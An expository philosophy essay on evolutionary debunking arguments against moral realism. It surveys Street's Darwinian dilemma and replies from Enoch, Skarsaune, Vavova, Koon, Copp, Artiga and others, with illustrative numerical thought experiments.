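Some water fleas grow a pointed helmet if they detect a predator's chemicals while developing. Genetically identical fleas in safe water don't grow one. Biologists call this adaptive plasticity, meaning selection has favoured a way of responding to conditions instead of a single fixed trait.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think something similar is true of moral attitudes towards outsiders. When people grow up with signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as infectious disease, violence between groups or fierce competition for food, they tend to develop a tribal morality that gives outsiders little weight. When those dangers recede, a more inclusive morality can develop. On this account, morality can change within a generation or two although the underlying dispositions stay the same. That answers the objection about speed and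 still gives natural selection an important role.

The conditions people grow up in determine where the attractors are. Suppose that 80 per cent of children who grow up under threat become tribal, compared with 20 per cent of those who grow up in safety. Suppose also that war breaks out whenever more than half of adults are tribal, and that war threatens every child. A peaceful country then stays 20 per cent tribal and a warring one stays 80 per cent tribal, although the children in both have the same inherited dispositions.

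Suppose a famine strikes the peaceful country. If it threatens 40 per cent of the children, the next generation is 44 per cent tribal, peace holds, and the country returns to 20 per cent once the famine is over. If it threatens 60 per cent of them, the next generation is 56 per cent tribal, war breaks out, and the country moves to 80 per cent and stays there after the famine ends. So a temporary change in conditions can push a population into a different basin of attraction, and restoring the old conditions may not bring it back.

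Defenders of the theory need to specify in advance which conditions count as threatening. Some rich and secure societies have kept slaves, and some people in great danger have sheltered strangers. If defenders can always find a hidden threat in the first case and a hidden source of security in the second, the theory predicts nothing. Selection could also explain why fear makes people tribal but not why people who feel safe conclude that outsiders matter equally.

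### Telling the causes apart

A value shared across many societies could have become common through genetic selection, cultural selection or reasoning. Knowing that it is widespread isn't enough to tell these causes apart, so the useful evidence is about how people acquire the value and what makes them give it up.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
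| Genetic selection | Children develop the value even where adults don't teach it, and it responds to ancient cues that no longer serve their purpose | Children everywhere may face the same problem and solve it for themselves |
| Cultural selection | The value spreads along routes of contact, and gains where its holders prosper, attract imitators or seem to get results | People may also pass on good arguments along those routes |
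| Reasoning | Unconnected people accept the value after considering the same arguments, even when it costs them, and give it up if the arguments fail | People often look for reasons to support what they already feel |

Twin studies provide only limited evidence of how far evolution has shaped human values. They measure how far genes explain the differences between people, so they could miss an inherited tendency that everyone has. For example, genes explain why humans have five fingers on each hand, but accidents cause most of the differences in how many fingers people have. Also, if genes do explain some of the differences in moral opinion, this doesn't show that selection favoured any of those opinions.

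Singh's account suggests a more direct test. If people hold a belief because it seems useful, they should rely on it less when something else seems to work better, even if the belief works as well as before. People who hold a value because of an argument should be more affected by a flaw in the argument than by a more useful alternative.

The causes can also depend on each other. Suppose researchers compared how people in safe and dangerous places responded to the same argument for treating outsiders equally. If the argument changed minds in both places, that would favour reasoning as the explanation. If people in safe places became more inclusive without hearing it, that would favour adaptive plasticity. But the argument might persuade only people who already felt safe. The change would then need both the safety and the argument, so it would make no sense to ask how much each contributed.

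## How do moral realists reply?

Few realists try to show that our ancestors benefited from perceiving moral truths. Most accept, at least for the sake of argument, that selection favoured useful values whether or not they were true. They then look for another explanation of why evolved beliefs match moral truths. Street thinks realists have no other explanation, so a single good one would defeat that step of her dilemma.

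### Survival and rights

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that realists must explain why our moral beliefs correlate with the moral truths. Two clocks in different rooms can show the same time, although neither affects the other, because one clockmaker set them both. Enoch offers a similar explanation, which he calls a pre-established harmony. If survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good, then selection pushed our ancestors roughly towards the moral truth by pushing them towards values that helped them survive and reproduce, even though nobody benefited from perceiving any moral truth. This is called a third-factor reply because a third thing, here the fact that some conduct promotes survival, both explains why people think the conduct good and helps to make it good.

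The obvious objection is that selection would have made us think survival good whether or not it is. But even if we grant Enoch's assumption that survival is somewhat good, not much follows. The rational lions in Street's thought experiment could argue in the same way that their approval of infanticide is roughly correct, because killing a rival's infants helps a male lion to reproduce and reproductive success is somewhat good. If the argument supports both human and lion morality, we can't use it to decide which to trust where they conflict. Enoch can answer that he claims only a rough match between our moral beliefs and the truth, which reflection can improve, but then we have to rely mainly on reflection to find out which of them are true.

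Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, describes a similar reply by the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, which concerns the belief that one has rights. Holding this belief requires understanding what a right is, which takes advanced cognitive faculties. Wielenberg assumes that creatures with such faculties have rights, so anyone who believes that she has rights is correct, much as anyone who says "I can speak English" and understands it is correct. Selection favoured these faculties for other reasons, but they guarantee both the belief and its truth.

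Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* points out that this argument assumes that there are rights and that they depend on certain faculties. Wielenberg defends the first assumption by saying that debunkers themselves argue that people would lack moral knowledge even if there were moral truths. Vavova replies that supposing there are some moral truths is different from supposing that a particular moral claim is one of them. The argument also covers very little, since it doesn't show which rights a person has or whether babies have any.

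### Skarsaune's two cases

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune replies to Street without asserting any moral truth. He considers the claim (P) that pleasure is usually good for the person who enjoys it and pain is usually bad for the person who suffers it. He argues that a realist has a good answer to Street whether P is true or false. Since P must be one or the other, the realist doesn't need to say which.

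Suppose that P is true. Those of our ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and a good standing in the group pursued these things more vigorously and left more offspring. Insofar as such dispositions were heritable, they spread, and they influenced what people judged to be good. So selection led people to value these things by making them pleasant. But if pleasure is usually good, making something pleasant also usually makes it good. Had humans evolved to enjoy eating grass, eating grass would have been good for them, and they would have thought so. Pain works the same way in reverse. On this view, pleasure is good independently of selection, which only determined what people take pleasure in. The belief and the value therefore arose together, without anyone having to detect a value that was already there.

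This mechanism doesn't explain every evolved value. Skarsaune finds three in Street's paper that seem to have little to do with pleasure: returning good for good and ill for ill, admiring altruists, and caring less about outsiders. He thinks these have a weaker hold on us. Christian ethics rejects retaliation, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and many people reject bias against outsiders. But hardly anyone can avoid thinking that starving or breaking a leg is bad. If so, selection pushed us towards the truth in the cases where its influence was strongest.

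Suppose that P is false, so that either pleasure isn't usually good or pain isn't usually bad. If pleasure isn't usually good for the person who has it, we are wrong to think that we have more reason to eat food we like than food we dislike, or that a happy day at the beach is better than a boring day at the office. It would also be hard to see why anyone else should try to please us, so army cooks would have no reason to make the food tasty. If pain isn't usually bad, a headache is no reason to take an aspirin, a dentist has no reason to use an anaesthetic, and the pain that torture causes is no reason against it. Many or even most of our evaluative beliefs would then be false.

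Street objects that realism implies widespread error if selection and moral truth are unrelated. Skarsaune accepts this implication when P is false, but he doesn't think it counts against realism, because in that case there really would be widespread error, whatever theory of value we held.

How far this helps depends on how many of our values come from pleasure and pain. Suppose that P is true, that 90 per cent of the evaluative beliefs that come from pleasure and pain are correct, and that only 30 per cent of the rest are. If 60 per cent of our evaluative beliefs come from pleasure and pain, 66 per cent of the total are correct. If only 30 per cent do, the figure falls to 48 per cent. Skarsaune acknowledges that this part of his argument is less conclusive than the rest. He adds that realists expect more moral error than antirealists do, so they can accept a fair amount of it.

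Arguing from both cases also doesn't tell us which case we are in. Someone who learns that she may be colour-blind could say that her eyesight is fine if most of the things she calls green are green, and that many of her beliefs are false if they aren't. Both statements are true, but they shouldn't reassure her. Skarsaune has shown that realism doesn't by itself lead to widespread error, but anyone who wants to know whether her own values are correct still has to decide whether P is true.

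### The Pain Dilemma

Street expected realists to appeal to pain, and she answers with a second dilemma, the Pain Dilemma. She thinks a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it minds it. On her definition, a creature in pain unreflectively takes the sensation to count in favour of doing whatever would stop it. The sufferer's reaction is at least part of what makes the sensation a pain, just as Juliet's love makes Romeo her beloved. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they have the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them. By Street's definition, they are no longer in pain.

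A realist who rejects this definition has to allow that a whole species might enjoy pain as we enjoy a massage, and it is hard to believe that pain would be bad for that species. A realist who accepts it admits, according to Street, that pain is bad only because of the sufferer's evaluative attitudes, so its badness would not be the independent truth that the realist wanted.

Skarsaune replies that Street is attacking a straw man. He says she treats four states of mind as one: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to stop it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. Pain can't require beliefs about reasons or badness, because animals without such concepts feel pain. It may well require dislike, but leading realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel never claimed that pain would be bad even if the sufferer had no negative reaction to it. They claim that someone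 in pain who judges that her pain isn't bad is mistaken.

Street's own example of Hitler supports this reply, because she lets realists count his attitudes among the facts that made him depraved. Similarly, a sufferer's dislike of her pain could be one of the facts that make it bad, without its badness depending on what anyone, including her, thinks about it.

The two sides still disagree about some cases. Suppose an ascetic hates the pain of his hair shirt but judges that the pain gives him no reason to take it off, and all his other attitudes support this judgement. A realist like Skarsaune would say the ascetic is almost certainly wrong. Street would say that depends on whether his dislike or his considered judgement carries more weight among his own attitudes. So Skarsaune can consistently be a realist about pain, but the Pain Dilemma's failure doesn't show that he is right.

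### May a realist assume a moral truth?

Enoch assumes that survival is good, Wielenberg assumes that people have rights, and anyone who wants reassurance from Skarsaune's argument has to assume P. A debunker will say that these beliefs are among those in doubt. Vavova compares such replies to the answer of a patient whose optometrist tells her she is colour-blind. The patient can't answer by looking at the wall and saying she can tell it is green.

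Vavova thinks that several well-known realists reply in much this way. Ronald Dworkin suggested that we count ourselves lucky that our moral judgements match the moral truths. Parfit held that we can trust some beliefs because we find them credible in themselves. But selection would have made useful beliefs seem credible even if they were false. Nagel reverses Street's argument and concludes that, since realism is true, the Darwinian account of moral judgement must be false. Vavova replies that we may be surer that kicking puppies is wrong than of anything in evolutionary psychology, but we can't be equally sure that it is wrong independently of all our attitudes.

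The realist's counter-charge is that nobody can defend beliefs of any kind without assuming something about their subject. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we may not rely on any of our senses, we can't show that they are reliable. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, separates two principles that a debunker might be using:

- *No Good*: a person can't rationally keep a belief unless she has good reason to think it true.
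- *Good*: a person can't rationally keep a belief once she has good reason to think it mistaken.

In both *No Good* and *Good*, a good reason has to be independent of the beliefs in doubt. Under *No Good*, we must give up any belief that we have no good reason to think is true. We would then have to give up everything we learn through our senses, even without an argument from evolution. A debunker who wants to cast doubt on morality in particular should therefore rely on *Good* and, like the optometrist, provide evidence of error.

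Vavova argues that a debunker can't provide this evidence without making moral assumptions. To conclude that selection led us astray, the debunker must assume that useful beliefs and true moral beliefs differ. Most of us accept this because of our other moral beliefs. For example, we think racism is wrong, although suspicion of people who looked different may have been useful to our ancestors. Someone who sets aside every moral belief can't give such examples. For all she knows, morality requires exactly what selection favoured. If the debunker lets her keep some moral beliefs, she can also keep the belief that pain is bad, and so can use the third-factor replies again.

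Debunking works better on a smaller scale. Studies have found that people prefer job applicants with typically white names to applicants with typically black names and identical CVs. Anyone who thinks race is irrelevant to the job has good reason to distrust such preferences, including her own. Vavova proposes as a rule of thumb that the more beliefs a debunking argument challenges, the weaker it is, because it leaves people with fewer beliefs from which to conclude that they are mistaken.

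### Beliefs from a roulette wheel

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, answers that people can discover they are unreliable about a subject while knowing nothing about it. Suppose a man learns that all his beliefs about "morphic resonance fields" came from a microchip that swindlers put in his brain to get at his inheritance. He should stop trusting those beliefs, although he has no idea what such fields are like or whether they exist. Koon argues that we should likewise become agnostic about morality if we learned that aliens had implanted our moral instincts to make us obedient. We would only have to give no special weight to the possibility that obedience is the highest good, without first assuming that it isn't.

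Koon argues more generally that we should estimate how reliable an ability is without using that ability. A person who has taken a drug that impairs her mathematical reasoning should set her mathematical intuitions aside, but she can still rely on what she knows about drugs. This rule excludes third-factor replies because they rely on the judgement that goodness is connected to well-being, which may come from the same moral instincts that are in doubt. Koon compares a realist who trusts her moral intuitions because they confirm her moral beliefs to an astrologer who has read in the stars that horoscopes are reliable.

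Koon thinks our moral instincts came from a process that had nothing to do with moral truth, since selection favoured them for promoting cooperation, and that they also depended on chance. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated, while bonobos are far more peaceful and coalitions of females dominate their groups. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent to the south, where bonobos evolved. If a few thousand gorillas could make so much difference, Koon argues, our own morality could easily have been different too, like the result of a roulette spin.

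The comparison answers Vavova, provided the wheel is fair. Suppose a wheel has ten pockets, each with a moral code that contradicts the other nine. Whichever code is true, a fair spin has at most a 1 in 10 chance of landing on it, and we can work this out without knowing anything about morality. But suppose the wheel is loaded, so that one code comes up 91 times in 100 and each of the others comes up once. The chance of landing on the true code is then 91 per cent if the favoured code is true, and 1 per cent if one of the others is. We now need to know something about morality to say whether the wheel is reliable.

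Koon accepts that selection would have produced a few instincts under almost any conditions, including the disposition to see one's own pain as bad and mothers' affection for their children. So the roulette argument is much weaker against P than against our beliefs about authority, property or outsiders. Against P, Koon has to rely on the point that selection favoured something other than truth, and on the claim that we should give no special weight to the possibility that usefulness and truth coincide here.

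Some realists reject that last claim. The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that certain basic moral claims are conceptual truths, so that someone who denied them would no longer be talking about morality. Vavova suggests that the badness of pain may be one such truth. If so, a debunker can't treat "pain is bad" and "pain is good" as two moral beliefs we might have ended up with. But creatures with other values could just as easily build those values into their own concepts, as Street said of people who tie the word "good" to whatever they happen to care about. We would then be certain that pain is "bad" in our sense, without knowing why our sense should matter more than theirs.

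### Could these beliefs easily have been false?

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues that information about a belief's origins, unless it is direct evidence that the belief is false, can undermine the belief only by giving us reason to suspect that it could easily have been false, or that we would still have held it if it had been. A belief could easily have been false if the facts could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, or if the belief could easily have been different while the facts stayed the same. Many realists think that basic moral truths are necessary, so those facts couldn't have been different. And if selection would have led almost any creature like us to think pain bad, we couldn't easily have believed otherwise. On these assumptions, if our belief that pain is bad is true, it could not easily have been false.

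On Clarke-Doane's view, strong selection can make a true belief more secure, because it makes us less likely to have missed the truth. Debunkers tend to say the opposite, that the more strongly selection favoured a belief, the less we should trust it. On Clarke-Doane's view, Koon's roulette argument is the right kind of challenge, because if it is right, many of our moral beliefs could easily have been different, though it does not challenge the belief that pain is bad.

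But a belief can seem unjustified even when it couldn't easily have been false. Suppose that a cult has always taught that the billionth digit of pi is 7, because 7 is its sacred number, and that a child in the cult couldn't easily have come to believe anything else. If the digit is 7, it is necessarily 7, so her belief couldn't easily have been false. But once she learns why the cult teaches this, she should surely think it has only about a 1 in 10 chance of being right.

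A defender of the modal argument can say that the cult's method is the problem, because it would give wrong answers about most other digits. That seems right. But then we have to ask whether the process that led us to think pain is bad would give wrong answers to other moral questions, and we can't answer that question without relying on some moral beliefs.

Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, say that an adequate reply must claim either that moral facts explain our moral beliefs or that our beliefs explain the facts. They argue that anyone who thinks neither is true should give up those beliefs. Their argument fits the cult case well, since the digit has nothing to do with why the child holds her belief. It is less clearly fair to Skarsaune, who holds that the pleasure people take in food both explains why they think eating is good and makes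 eating good for them. On his account, the belief and the goodness are connected by more than luck, though the goodness itself does nothing to produce the belief.

### Working out moral truths by reasoning

Other realists deny that selection explains most of our considered moral beliefs. William FitzPatrick argues that people can reflect autonomously. Evolution gave them general intelligence, cultures trained it, and they can now use it to accept a moral conclusion because they see the reasons for it. Similarly, we don't explain a mathematician's belief in a theorem by saying that it helped her ancestors reproduce. Parfit also argued that selection can't explain beliefs such as the golden rule, which seem to bring no reproductive advantage. Michael Huemer adds that many societies have turned against slavery and torture over the past few centuries, and he thinks the best explanation is partly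 that people came to see that these practices were wrong.

A debunker can try to explain the same changes through safety, wealth and trade. Street replies more generally that people can test a value only by relying on other values. The philosopher Joshua Greene makes a similar point with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". Vavova notes that this is correct only if we may not take any basic moral beliefs for granted. If a realist may assume that her own pain is bad, and that it makes no difference whose pain it is, she can conclude that a stranger's pain is bad too.

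But the second of those assumptions doesn't follow from the first. A rational lion could agree that pain is bad for whoever feels it and deny that this gives him any reason to spare another lion's cubs. So realists need reflection to provide an impartial premise as well as to draw conclusions from it. Selection probably didn't favour complete impartiality, so a debunker can't dismiss that premise as easily as the belief that survival is good. But the premise isn't true just because selection didn't favour it, and Koon argues that we have no other ability to check our moral beliefs that is free of similar doubts.

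### Is mathematics in the same position?

Simple arithmetic may face the dilemma too, even though a belief about how many lions are in a thicket is useful when it is true. We can explain why it is useful to believe that there are two without mentioning numbers: there is a lion in the thicket, there is a different lion in the thicket, and either might eat you. Many philosophers of mathematics think that numbers exist independently of us and have no effect on anything. If we can know about numbers anyway, a realist may ask why we can't know moral truths in the same way.

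Vavova observes that Street's claim about the vast range of possible value systems resembles a long-standing challenge to mathematical realism that doesn't depend on evolution. She takes this as a warning that the claim proves too much. A debunker can reply by giving up the view that numbers are independent objects while keeping ordinary facts, such as those about lions. Or they can point out that engineers test mathematics every time they build a bridge, whereas nothing similar tests whether outsiders deserve equal treatment. This second reply has some force, but a bridge that stands up is only weak evidence for the parts of mathematics more remote from such uses.

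### Reasons for belief

Realists also compare moral reasons with reasons for belief. If every tiger we have met ate meat, we have a reason to believe the next one will too. Selection would have favoured people who reasoned this way, because they formed correct beliefs about tigers. But they gained nothing from perceiving an independent truth about which facts are reasons for which beliefs. If Street's argument discredits moral reasons, it seems to discredit reasons for belief too. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt reply.

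Street accepts the comparison and has argued against realism about reasons for belief. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out one of her arguments. She imagines Ben, who agrees that the evidence makes life on the moon very unlikely but says that there is life there, because he counts only what is amusing as a reason for belief. Street thinks Ben doesn't really believe this, because part of believing something is treating evidence as a reason for or against it. If so, nobody who has beliefs can be badly wrong about the principle that evidence gives reasons for belief, and Street takes this to mean that the principle depends on our attitudes. The paper replies that another version of Ben could treat evidence as a reason while considering this principle, and still form the genuine but mistaken belief that it is false.

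Vavova argues that someone who attacks all reasons at once, including reasons for belief, can't give anyone a reason to accept the attack. Koon thinks this doesn't save moral beliefs. In his example, Eric has just formed opinions on several difficult moral questions when he learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all his judgements about what he ought to do or believe. He can't fully trust his judgement about how to respond to this news, but it would be absurd for him to conclude that his new moral opinions are therefore safe, and he should suspend judgement about all of it.

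Koon adds that most debunkers, like Street, avoid contradicting themselves because they are not realists about reasons for belief. Scientists also know much less about how standards of evidence evolved than about how morality did, so a debunking argument against those standards would be premature. Still, Koon concedes that moral realism and realism about reasons for belief are likely to be either both true or both false. Street has to accept that even the evidence's support for Darwin's theory ultimately depends on our attitudes. This view is consistent, but many people will find it harder to believe than moral realism.

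### Would moral knowledge settle what to do?

Timothy Williamson defends moral realism and replies to Street in *Good as Usual* (2025). In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane accepts for the sake of argument that there are independent truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them, but argues that this knowledge still wouldn't settle what to do.

Suppose that humans know what they ought to do, that rational lions know what they "ought-for-lions" to do, and that each phrase refers to a real property. Neither group is mistaken about its own property, but someone who knew all the facts about both could still wonder which to act on. Moore asked whether something with a given natural property was good. Clarke-Doane asks a similar question about goodness and obligation themselves, namely whether to do what is good or obligatory. A realist can reply that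 wondering what to do is the same as wondering what one ought to do, so someone who knows what they ought to do has nothing left to ask. If Clarke-Doane is right that these are different questions, realists could fully answer Street's challenge without settling what to do.

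## Could moral facts be facts about what selection favours?

Enoch and Skarsaune connect selection with moral truth through a further fact about survival or pleasure. A moral naturalist can propose a more direct connection. If moral facts are natural facts that our ancestors benefited from noticing, selection may have made people good at noticing them.

Street raises this objection to her own argument. She accepts that selection gave people the ability to detect fires, predators and cliffs. Suppose wrongness just is damage to the cooperation that a group depends on. A hunter who noticed his partner hiding meat would then have noticed something wrong, and he would have gained by noticing it. Selection could even explain why people care so much about such facts.

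*Darwinian Normative Skepticism* distinguishes this reply from a more modest one. The naturalist claims that there was selection *for* dispositions that are reliable about what people ought to do, while the modest reply is only that there was selection *of* such dispositions. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference with a toy that lets only small balls drop through its holes. If all the small balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. The paper argues that both replies face problems. The naturalist's reply would do more to answer Street, but it requires an account of which natural facts are the moral facts.

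### Morality as what a society needs

David Copp has one of the most developed accounts. Copp (2012), in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, starts from what he calls the problem of sociality, which is that people need to live in societies, but conflicts keep threatening to break societies up. A moral code that people widely accept can reduce the problem by making them readier to cooperate. Copp calls the code that would do this best the ideal code. On his view, an act is wrong if, and because, the ideal code forbids it.

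In an earlier version of his theory, Copp held that the correct moral code was the one a society would be rational to choose. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, he prefers to leave out the choice and define the correct code as the one that would best enable the society to meet its needs and further its values. He excludes the society's moral values from this test, so a society can't make persecution right just by believing in it.

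A whole society can therefore be mistaken about morality. Copp's example is a society whose members firmly believe birth control is wrong, although a code permitting it would serve their needs better. He also thinks wrongness is always relative to a society, much as an object's weight is relative to a gravitational field. Since all societies have the same basic needs, their ideal codes may still have a lot in common.

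If Copp is right about what wrongness is, evolved moral beliefs could well be roughly correct, because conduct that helps a society meet its needs often helps its members survive and have children. Copp calls this quasi-tracking. It is weaker than the tracking account, since it doesn't require that moral beliefs spread because they were true.

The match can also be quite poor. Suppose a valley can comfortably feed 1,000 people, and half of its 1,000 inhabitants think birth control is wrong. That half grows by 10 per cent a generation, while the other half just replaces itself. After ten generations the valley has about 1,800 people, and 72 per cent of them oppose birth control. By Copp's test their view is probably mistaken, but selection has made it the majority view.

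In her reply to Copp, according to Artiga's *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Street agrees that useful beliefs and the moral truths largely coincide, but thinks Copp fails to explain why. *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument* summarises her complaint: Copp relies on his own moral intuitions about what the moral truths are. This seems a fair description of the difficulty, because somebody in the valley who felt that large families were a sacred duty would find a different theory of wrongness obvious.

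Street also concluded that Copp isn't the kind of realist her dilemma is aimed at, in a passage quoted by the online commenter angra mainyu. Copp's view of reasons may help explain why. He thinks the ideal code determines what people have most moral reason to do, while a separate norm, which favours living by one's own values, determines what they have most practical reason to do. Tom, who could easily repay his loan but doesn't, may have decisive moral reason to repay it and decisive practical reason to keep the money. The realists Street is attacking think there is a further truth about what Tom should do, whatever he values. Copp can do without that truth, but then he has defended less than those realists want.

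### Which natural facts are the moral ones?

Street begins her reply to naturalists in general with the test that Railton's account failed. To count as a realist in her sense, a naturalist has to say that goodness would have consisted in the same natural facts even if people had cared about entirely different things.

Rigidifying the word "good", which means tying it to whatever our actual attitudes pick out, doesn't pass the test either. Suppose we said, in this sense, that the good is one set of natural facts, N, and creatures with other attitudes said that it is another set, M. We wouldn't be disagreeing, just as two people on the telephone don't disagree when one says "it's morning here" and the other says "it's evening here". A genuine realist has to hold that at least one group is wrong about what is good, and that which group is wrong doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

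The naturalists Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink think that we have to find out which natural facts are moral facts by doing moral theory in the usual way. We start from the judgements that seem surest, such as that Hitler was depraved, and look for the features of his psychology that made him so. We then adjust our judgements until they fit with one another and with science. Street objects that this method relies throughout on judgements that selection has shaped. Her dilemma therefore arises again for truths about which natural facts are moral facts, which she calls natural-normative identities.

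If selection has nothing to do with those identities, then for all we know we are skilfully detecting M when we ought to be detecting N. If the realist says instead that selection made us able to recognise the identities, the realist has to explain how recognising them helped anyone. A mother who noticed and cared that her baby was hungry would feed it. It is hard to see what she would gain by also knowing that goodness is identical with meeting needs. Street thinks this version of the tracking account is even less plausible than the original.

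Two philosophers in the overcrowded valley might agree that birth control reduces both hunger and the number of descendants. One thinks wrongness is whatever prevents a society from meeting its needs, and the other thinks it is whatever reduces the number of descendants. Selection may have made both of them good at noticing hunger and counting children, but those abilities don't help them decide which of these facts is relevant to wrongness.

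A naturalist can answer that chemists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, even though knowing this didn't help our ancestors either. But chemists could test the idea with experiments whose results didn't depend on their existing beliefs about water, whereas Sturgeon and Brink have to test moral theories largely against moral judgements. Street's objection is therefore about as strong as her earlier claim that reflection can't correct evolved values. A realist who rejects that claim can also reject the objection, but one who accepts the claim gains nothing by becoming a naturalist.

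### Artiga's defence of tracking

Marc Artiga thinks philosophers have dismissed the tracking account too quickly. He argues that three common objections to it fail, and that Street therefore hasn't ruled it out. He doesn't try to show that the account is true, which would require showing that there are moral facts.

One objection is that the adaptive link account is simpler because it does without moral facts. Artiga replies that Street starts her dilemma by assuming, for the sake of argument, that realism is true, and so that moral facts exist. He compares the objection to arguing that a world without angels is simpler than a world with them, and then adding that our beliefs about angels probably don't track any, which adds nothing to the argument. And if moral facts are social facts that everyone accepts anyway, they don't make the world any less simple.

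This answers only part of the objection. An explanation can be needlessly complicated even if everything it mentions exists. The moon exists, for example, but we don't need to mention it to explain a burnt dinner. Street can likewise suppose that moral facts exist and still deny that we need them to explain why parents feel bound to their children.

Another objection is that moral facts don't seem able to affect anybody's survival. Artiga points out that this is an old problem for realists, so Street's argument doesn't make it any worse. Naturalists can also reply that if the wrongness of hoarding consists in the damage it does, then the wrongness has whatever effects the damage has. Artiga adds that some non-naturalists, such as Shafer-Landau, think moral facts inherit their effects from the natural facts that make them up.

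The objection Artiga takes most seriously is that the adaptive link account explains our moral beliefs better. He answers that we have to choose between two explanations only if they conflict, and that these two may both be true. For example, crickets have fine hairs at the back of the body. When a predator moves, it disturbs the air, the hairs bend, a nerve cell fires and the cricket runs the other way. This mechanism spread partly because the nerve cell fired often enough when there was a predator, and partly because the cricket then ran. An accurate signal would have been useless if the cricket had stood still, and running would have wasted energy if the signal had nothing to do with predators. Artiga suggests that moral beliefs may have spread in the same way, both because they were often true and because of what they made people do.

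He takes this from teleosemantics, a family of theories according to which what a mental state represents depends on what selection favoured it for. On Fred Dretske's version, a state needn't represent anything accurately before selection favours it. A nerve signal might happen to trigger a useful movement whenever a predator is near, and it comes to represent predators only after selection has preserved this arrangement. Moral beliefs could therefore have come to track something even if they spread purely because of their effects on behaviour.

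Artiga is right that usefulness and truth can go together. But the cricket's predators are like the fires and cliffs that Street already exempts from her argument, and she denies that obligations are like these. The comparison works only if the obligation consists in something like the child's need, and Street says we can't establish that kind of identity.

Teleosemantics may also imply that too many moral judgements are true. Suppose outsiders seldom returned favours, and people therefore came to feel that outsiders deserve less. By the standard applied to the cricket, perhaps this feeling represents that outsiders seldom return favours, and is often accurate. A realist who thinks the feeling is a moral mistake needs to explain why it represents something else.

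Hull, in *Tracking the Moral Truth*, defends a different possibility. Natural selection can't see, but it produced animals that can. Similarly, it might have produced some creatures that can recognise moral truth, even if moral truth had no influence on selection. This is a good reason not to conclude that we can't recognise moral truth just because selection can't. But it doesn't explain how we would have gained the ability. Eyes spread because seeing was useful, and a similar explanation isn't available if moral truth had no influence on selection.

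### Is whatever lasts good?

A bolder naturalist could identify goodness with whatever survives selection, without appealing to the needs of societies. Several proposals come close to this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that values began with the need of living things to maintain themselves. For a bacterium, food is good and poison is bad, so it swims toward food and away from poison. More complex animals have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, which are internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it.

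Heylighen describes an organism's instinctive values as its "internal representation of the fitness demands imposed by natural selection". This representation can be wrong, as when an animal likes the taste of a sweet but poisonous fruit. The fruit is bad for the animal however much it enjoys the taste, which gives the naturalist a standard that doesn't depend on what the animal wants.

Equating what is good with what selection favours has some appeal as an account of what is good for an organism, but it would make a strange account of morality. On that account, a male lion that kills a rival's cubs is responding accurately to what increases its fitness, while a couple who use contraception because they are happy as they are would be making a mistake. Heylighen doesn't draw these conclusions. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and that morality, unlike many intuitive values,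 also involves explicit and increasingly impartial reasoning about how actions affect others.

Another proposal, the extinction criterion, sorts terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, by whether the values and the people who hold them are likely to survive. A value fails if it leads its holders to destroy themselves or if nobody passes it on. Countless values that contradict one another would pass, so the proposal leaves the choice among them to people's attitudes.

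Even the part that is meant to be objective relies on an attitude. The criterion appeals to people who don't want to devote themselves to something that will die out, but not everyone feels this way. A woman who cares for the last speakers of a dying language may know that nobody will share her concern in a century, and think it no less worthwhile. A value may also disappear because its goal has been achieved, as it would for someone who wanted above all to rid the world of smallpox.

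A third proposal draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who thought that some processes have final causes. A final cause is a general type of result that a process tends towards by whatever route is available. If you want a cup of tea, for example, any cup will do, and your desire helps to explain why you go to the kitchen. Similarly, selection preserves hearts of many designs because they all pump blood. Some philosophers suggest that real values are final causes and so help to explain how creatures evolved, contrary to Street's view that the explanation doesn't need them.

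But selection preserves traits for all sorts of results. It preserves snake venom because the venom kills, and a virus's outer coat because the coat gets the virus into cells. If every such result is a value, efficient infection is one. If only some are, we need another standard to identify them, and Peirce's account of causes doesn't provide it.

### Hume, Moore and a cruel survivor

David Hume complained that writers on morality go from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be without explaining the step. Hull applies Hume's point to selection. Suppose that people who believe cooperation is good have more descendants. That would explain why the belief is common. But to conclude that cooperation is good, we need a further premise, such as "whatever promotes well-being is good", and we can't get that premise from facts about descendants.

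The social Darwinists of the late nineteenth century inferred what is good from what selection favours, with little argument. Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", and the sociologist William Graham Sumner opposed state help for the poor, partly because they thought competition improved society by weeding out the unfit. They treated success as a sign of merit. But in biology "fit" only means suited to the conditions, and the conditions can include a government that feeds people. Selection can also favour helping others, so even someone who wanted to imitate nature would have no general reason to let the poor starve.

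Copp accepts the gap between "is" and "ought", but he denies that it threatens naturalism. Borrowing a comparison from Sturgeon, he argues that no set of purely physical statements entails a biological statement, yet biological facts are natural facts. Moral facts may likewise be natural even if we can't deduce them from other natural facts. This is a good defence of naturalism in general, but it doesn't justify inferring that a code is good from the fact that it has lasted.

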